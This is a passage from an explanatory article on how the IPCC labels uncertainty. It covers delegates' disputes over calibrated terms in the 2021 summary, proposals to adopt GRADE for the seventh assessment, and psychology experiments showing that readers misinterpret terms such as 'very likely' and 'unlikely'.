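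In the fifth report, IPCC authors called a collapse this century of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, "very unlikely", with high confidence. That limited the chance to 10%. In 2021 they had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100, and gave no likelihood. This followed the guidance note, but readers no longer had the 10% limit. For sea level, the same Working Group gave a likelihood even though its confidence was also medium.

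### Bargaining over labels

When governments meet to approve a Summary for Policymakers, authors attend to defend the science. O'Reilly used published records of the July and August 2021 online session to study how delegates argued over the terms in the Working Group I summary.

Saudi Arabia's delegation raised calibrated language most persistently, and objected to the word "unequivocally" in the headline on human influence. India added that confidence and likelihood varied across the atmosphere, ocean and land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of Working Group I, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact and that the authors agreed. Delegates compromised by keeping the word but replacing "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean and land".

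In another dispute, Saudi Arabia preferred "main" to "dominant" to describe a cause of warming. It argued that "dominant" was not a calibrated term, and that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". The second argument confused the share of warming due to a cause with the probability that the finding is correct. Authors can be more than 90% sure that a cause accounts for more than 50% of the warming.

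Germany's delegate asked why the authors called it only "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean surface, rather than stating it as fact. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference in the near term or at low levels of warming.

O'Reilly reads the Saudi interventions as a way to slow the session and cast doubt on findings that were hard to quantify. She also suggests that authors use more confidence terms because they expect such challenges. Janzwood's interviews only partly support this. Authors said they kept low-confidence findings out of the summary because governments would question them, but they also said that approval sessions seldom dwelt on particular uncertainty terms. They were describing the 2019 reports, and other sessions may differ. If O'Reilly is right, governments have more influence over which findings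 authors put forward than over how they label them.

### Whether "likely" findings come true

Nobody appears to have checked whether IPCC findings prove correct as often as their likelihood terms imply. Researchers have compared warming projections with later measurements, but this tests the models rather than the authors' choice of terms.

Such a check would need many findings whose outcomes are known. Out of 50 "likely" findings, about 33 or more should prove true if the authors judged well. If they were overconfident and only half of such findings were true, the count would be around 25. Chance alone can easily move a count like this by three or four, so 50 independent findings would be just enough to tell the difference. Findings in one report often share models and data, so in practice the test would need more. It could reveal overconfidence but not excessive caution, because "likely"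 covers probabilities up to 100%, and even 50 true findings out of 50 would fit the term.

Some findings do cover a specific period. In one that Kause and colleagues used in their survey, IPCC authors judged it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 would be more than 1.5°C above the 1850–1900 average. 2024 was above 1.5°C, but the finding concerns a 20-year average, so nobody can tell whether it was right until the period ends. Many other projections apply only if emissions follow a particular path, and actual emissions may not follow any of the paths the authors considered.

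### Plans for the seventh assessment

Authors are already drafting the seventh report, and the 2010 guidance note is still the IPCC's reference for rating confidence. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing that organisers wrote for two workshops in Reading, England, in February 2026, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC has not reviewed or endorsed the briefing. One workshop covered Indigenous, local and practitioner knowledge, and the IPCC published a report on it in June. The other covered assessment methods, including systematic reviews and AI, but no report on it appears to have been published by early December.

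The most developed proposal for change concerns studies that measure what a climate policy achieved after a government introduced it. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) argue that confidence levels often rest on expert judgment that other people could not replicate. The group includes Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance note. They want authors in Working Groups II and III to base confidence on systematic reviews, in which researchers state how they search the literature and select studies, and assess the quality of each study. Where no such review exists, they suggest intermediate steps.

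Their proposal follows an earlier one by Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*. GRADE is a system that medical researchers use to rate how certain they can be about the effect of a treatment. A body of randomised trials usually starts at "high" certainty and a body of observational studies at "low". Reviewers then consider five possible weaknesses and lower the rating where they find serious problems. A review of whether carbon taxes cut emissions might run into all five:

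- **Risk of bias:** countries that adopted a tax may have been cutting emissions anyway.
- **Inconsistency:** studies may find large effects in some countries and none in others.
- **Indirectness:** most of the evidence may come from rich countries, while the question concerns poorer ones.
- **Imprecision:** the estimates may be too uncertain to distinguish a small effect from a large one.
- **Publication bias:** researchers who found no effect may not have published.

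An IPCC team considers many of the factors used in GRADE when it rates evidence, but doesn't have to report a judgment on each. GRADE has no separate scale for agreement among experts. Conflicting results count as inconsistency, which avoids the overlap between evidence and agreement that Harris and Wüthrich criticised in the IPCC's grid.

GRADE would not suit every IPCC finding. Governments do not assign carbon taxes at random, so most policy studies would start with a "low" rating and few would rise much above it. GRADE was also not designed for findings that rest on physical theory and climate models. The IPCC's workshop paper presents GRADE as a complement to the 2010 note, and Miersch and colleagues limit their framework to quantitative studies of policy.

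The workshop paper also rules out using AI to assign confidence and likelihood ratings, arguing that they require human judgment and sometimes knowledge that experts have not yet published. It cites tests in which general-purpose language models were overconfident and specialised ones struggled to capture the reasoning behind IPCC confidence levels. Those results cover only the models tested, so they are weak support for the paper's broader view that the limits are inherent in how AI works. Scoring a model against the published labels also means treating those labels as correct, although IPCC authors disagree about how to use them.

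It is unclear when the new reports will appear. In October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree on publication dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In early December they approved a 2027 budget but postponed the decision on dates to a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

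## How readers understand the terms

Most readers who see "very likely" in an IPCC report take it to mean a probability below the IPCC's minimum of 90%. Psychologists have tested this repeatedly since the 2007 report, and the size of the error varies with the reader and the sentence's topic.

### The experiment of 2009

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports a study of 223 people aged 18 to 71, who were recruited through a University of Illinois newsletter and paid $10 each. Students made up 60% of the group. Each participant read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, about topics such as heat waves, hurricanes and sea level. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" appeared in one. For each sentence, participants used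 a slider to give the probability they thought the IPCC authors meant, and then the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button to open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third saw the official range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it, 5 or 10 percentage points wide. The table below combines the first two groups, whose text had no numbers, into one group and the last two into another.

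| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, words only | Median estimate, words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The median answers for "likely" and "very likely" were close to the official ranges, but individual answers varied widely. A quarter of participants read "very likely" as less than 70%. When the text gave no numbers, 53% of best estimates fell outside the official range, and 64% of participants put at least two terms in the wrong order, for example by giving "likely" a higher probability than "very likely". Access to the table of definitions helped only a little.

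The wording of the sentences may partly explain the poor result for "very unlikely". To get the same number of sentences for each term, the researchers reversed four of the IPCC's statements, so participants read, for instance, that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Anyone who missed one of the negatives would have given a high number. But only one of the three "very unlikely" sentences was reversed, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

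### Readers in other countries

Budescu's group repeated the test with a national sample of Americans in 2012 and with people in 24 countries in 2014. In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting in Oslo, Budescu (2016) reports that the 2014 survey drew almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight IPCC sentences, either with a link to the table of definitions or with the numbers printed beside the words. In every sample, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended.

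*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 27% of answers fell inside the official ranges when the text did not include the numbers. Participants opened the table of ranges about one time in eight. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the vast majority of people took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%.

Translation can add errors. In *Lost in translation?* (2013), the psychologists Harris, Corner and colleagues showed the terms, without climate sentences or definitions, to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Shandong, China. They then repeated the test with 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan, China. Both Chinese groups gave a median of 50% for "likely" and 70% for "very likely". For "virtually certain", which means above 99%, the median was 86.5% among the Chinese students and 80% among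 people in the Jinan park.

British readers were generally closer than Chinese readers to the IPCC's definitions, but only two of the 110 London students matched all seven definitions. In Hyde Park, one person reasoned aloud that "exceptionally unlikely" should get a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. In the park study, however, Chinese readers did better than British readers on "very unlikely".

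Harris and colleagues also found that the Chinese edition of the 2007 report had mistranslated "unlikely" as a phrase that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave that phrase a probability of zero. The problem with "likely" is harder to fix by retranslating. The IPCC used *kěnéng*, which Chinese speakers in an earlier study had applied to probabilities from 20% to 95%.

### Why estimates drift towards 50%

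One reason is that the IPCC defines its extreme terms more strictly than most people do. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, used answers from the American part of the 2014 survey to work out which probabilities people naturally attach to each term. One method used people's best estimates, and a second also used their lowest and highest estimates.

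| Term | IPCC | From best estimates | From full ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

When Ho and colleagues applied these ranges to British and Australian answers, 41% to 50% of estimates fell inside them, compared with 25% to 27% for the IPCC's ranges. Some of that gain comes simply from using a wider range for "very likely", which includes more answers. The four terms together also had to cover the whole scale, which is why an event with a 45% chance could count as "likely". If the IPCC adopted these definitions, it would need new words for findings with a probability above 90%.

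The limits of the probability scale also distort average answers. Someone who misjudges "virtually certain" can only guess too low, so a few very low answers pull the mean towards the middle. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 149 British residents what five of the IPCC's terms meant. For "virtually certain", the median answer was 95% and the mean was 92%. For "exceptionally unlikely", the median was 5% and the mean was 10%.

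How people interpret the terms also depends on the subject. "Likely" had a median of 70% in that study, which involved lottery tickets, and a mean of 75% when Wintle and colleagues asked people about the word on its own. The mean was only 54% in the 2012 survey, where Americans read climate sentences. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reports an average of 84% for "very likely" in health research. So people don't always interpret the terms as weakly as they did in the climate surveys.

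Prior beliefs about climate change may explain part of the difference. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net (Verma, Howgego and Padma) that some participants may have let their own views affect their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. In the 2012 and 2014 surveys, estimates were correlated with ideology and with beliefs about climate change. In the 2009 experiment, estimates had no consistent link with attitudes, perhaps because the sample was small and came from one university community. If beliefs do affect the answers, some apparent misunderstanding is really disagreement, since a sceptic might know exactly what "very likely" means and still answer 50%.

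People also interpret a term differently depending on how common the event is. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of Scottish avalanche forecasts, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. Some may regard even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche as high.

The evidence is mixed on how an event's severity affects the way people interpret probability words. Patt and Schrag found in 2003 that speakers and listeners interpret these words differently, and that their interpretations depend on the event's severity. According to Budescu and colleagues, they suspected that this would lead the public to underestimate the probabilities in IPCC reports. Readers might do so if they expect warnings of disaster to be exaggerated and discount the words accordingly. But Harris and Corner found in 2011 that people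 read a term as a higher probability when the outcome is very bad. That could help explain why readers overestimate the probability of "very unlikely" disasters, but not why they underestimate the probability of "very likely" heat waves.

### What "unlikely" suggests

Two phrases can convey the same probability but leave different impressions. In a 2020 study by Juanchich and colleagues, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told there was "a small probability" of one. "Unlikely" draws attention to the chance that nothing will happen.

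*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility", and took both to mean a probability of about 20%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When shown a graph of sea-level projections, 60% chose a rise outside the range of the models as an example of an "unlikely" rise, while 11% did so for "a small possibility".

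In another experiment, 802 people read an IPCC projection about warming of 3°C and estimated how many scientists out of 100 would agree with it. The average estimate was 42 when the projection called such warming "unlikely", 59 for "a small probability" and 62 for "a 10–33% probability". Saying that warming would "likely" not reach 3°C didn't raise the average, which was 40.

Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive wording for low probabilities, but its effect on perceived scientific agreement largely disappeared when projections exceeded what people already expected. The wording did not affect people's concern about climate change in the 3°C experiment, though it did in a later one. There is also no correct answer to how many scientists would agree with such a projection, so a phrase that raises people's estimates isn't necessarily more accurate. "Unlikely" is still useful when authors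 want readers to dismiss a claim, such as that current warming is natural.

In 2021 IPCC authors began to use "low likelihood", and they used it more often than "unlikely". The new term may have much the same drawback as "unlikely". When asked to complete a sentence about a flood whose "likelihood is low", 86% of participants chose a reason why the flood would not happen.

### Printing the numbers beside the words

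The main remedy psychologists propose is to write the numerical range beside the term each time it appears, as in "very likely (90–100%)". Four studies have compared this with words alone or with a separate table. Three used IPCC sentences, while Wintle and colleagues used sentences from American intelligence reports, which have their own scale.

| Study | Best estimates inside the official range, no numbers in the text | With numbers in the text |
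|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2009 | 47% | 59% |
| United States, 2012 | 19–21% | 30% |
| 24 countries, 2014 | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, 2019 | 59–65% | 82% |

Numbers helped in every study, but in the two large climate surveys most answers were still wrong even when readers could see the correct range. Prior beliefs and the IPCC's nested ranges may both be causes. The American intelligence scale gives each term a separate range, with "likely" at 55–80%, so readers don't have to wonder whether it includes 95%. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that the European Food Safety Authority has also adapted the IPCC scale to use separate ranges. Notation also made a difference in an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, where people's estimates were less drawn to the middle when they read "66–100%" instead of ">66%".

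Stating a probability as a number may also affect decisions. Bodenberger and Thommes gave people lottery tickets that could pay 200 pence and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some learned that a win was "likely" and others that it had a 75% chance. Even people who understood "likely" as about 75% asked for 23 pence less than those given the number. The IPCC would usually print a range, which is vaguer than "75%", so the effect could be smaller.

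The IPCC's numerical ranges already define its likelihood terms, so the common objection that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence supports is a weak argument against printing those ranges. Wintle and colleagues report that analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit raised this objection when their director introduced numbers in 2004, but grew used to them.

The order of word and number may also affect how readers understand a term, since a reader who sees "unlikely" first may already be thinking of something that won't happen. Juanchich and colleagues cite experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, who tested both "unlikely (20% likelihood)" and "20% likelihood (unlikely)" because people tend to associate "unlikely" with impossibly extreme outcomes. Adding a number after the word may therefore correct the reader's estimate of the probability but leave the impression that the event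 won't happen.

Adding numbers would create less clutter than it may seem, because only likelihood terms would need them. More than nine in ten calibrated terms in the 2019 summaries were confidence levels. But this also means that adding numbers would leave most of the labels in such summaries unchanged.

The IPCC has not adopted the format as a rule. Its summaries define the terms in a footnote, as Mother Jones noted in *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about the proposal when Verma and colleagues asked them in 2014. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since people who misread a term have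 no reason to object.

In Oslo in 2016, Budescu asked the IPCC to print a numerical range with every term, to redefine the terms to match ordinary usage without overlaps, and to let authors narrow a range when they know enough. The 2010 guidance note already allows the last of these. A collaborator of Budescu's wrote in *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* (Shaping Tomorrow's World) that the IPCC had amended its guidelines partly in response to the 2009 experiment.

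### Confidence levels

Researchers know much less about how the public understands confidence levels, although the IPCC now uses them far more than likelihood terms. One risk is that readers discount a likelihood term when it comes with lower confidence, as IPCC authors did in the survey by Kause and colleagues. Those authors also gave wider probability ranges for likelihood terms in IPCC sentences than for the terms alone.

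Readers may also infer the quality of the evidence from the likelihood term, although the confidence level is meant to convey it. Juanchich and colleagues gave 497 people equivalent projections, for example that warming above 2°C was "unlikely" or that warming below 2°C was "likely". People thought the "likely" version was based on stronger evidence.

Juanchich and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people saw climate scientists' wide prediction intervals as less certain, even though a wider interval is more likely to contain the true value. Bradley and colleagues propose reporting a wide range with high confidence alongside a narrow one with medium confidence, but some readers might trust the narrow range more.

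It can also be unclear which part of a sentence a label covers. One sentence in the 2009 experiment stated that sea level about 125,000 years ago was "likely" 4 to 6 metres higher than in the 20th century, mainly because polar ice had retreated. "Likely" could apply to the height alone or to the cause as well. Participants gave one probability for the whole sentence, so their answers don't show which claim they had in mind. Similarly, a confidence level in brackets at the end of a long sentence might apply to the whole sentence or only to the last clause.
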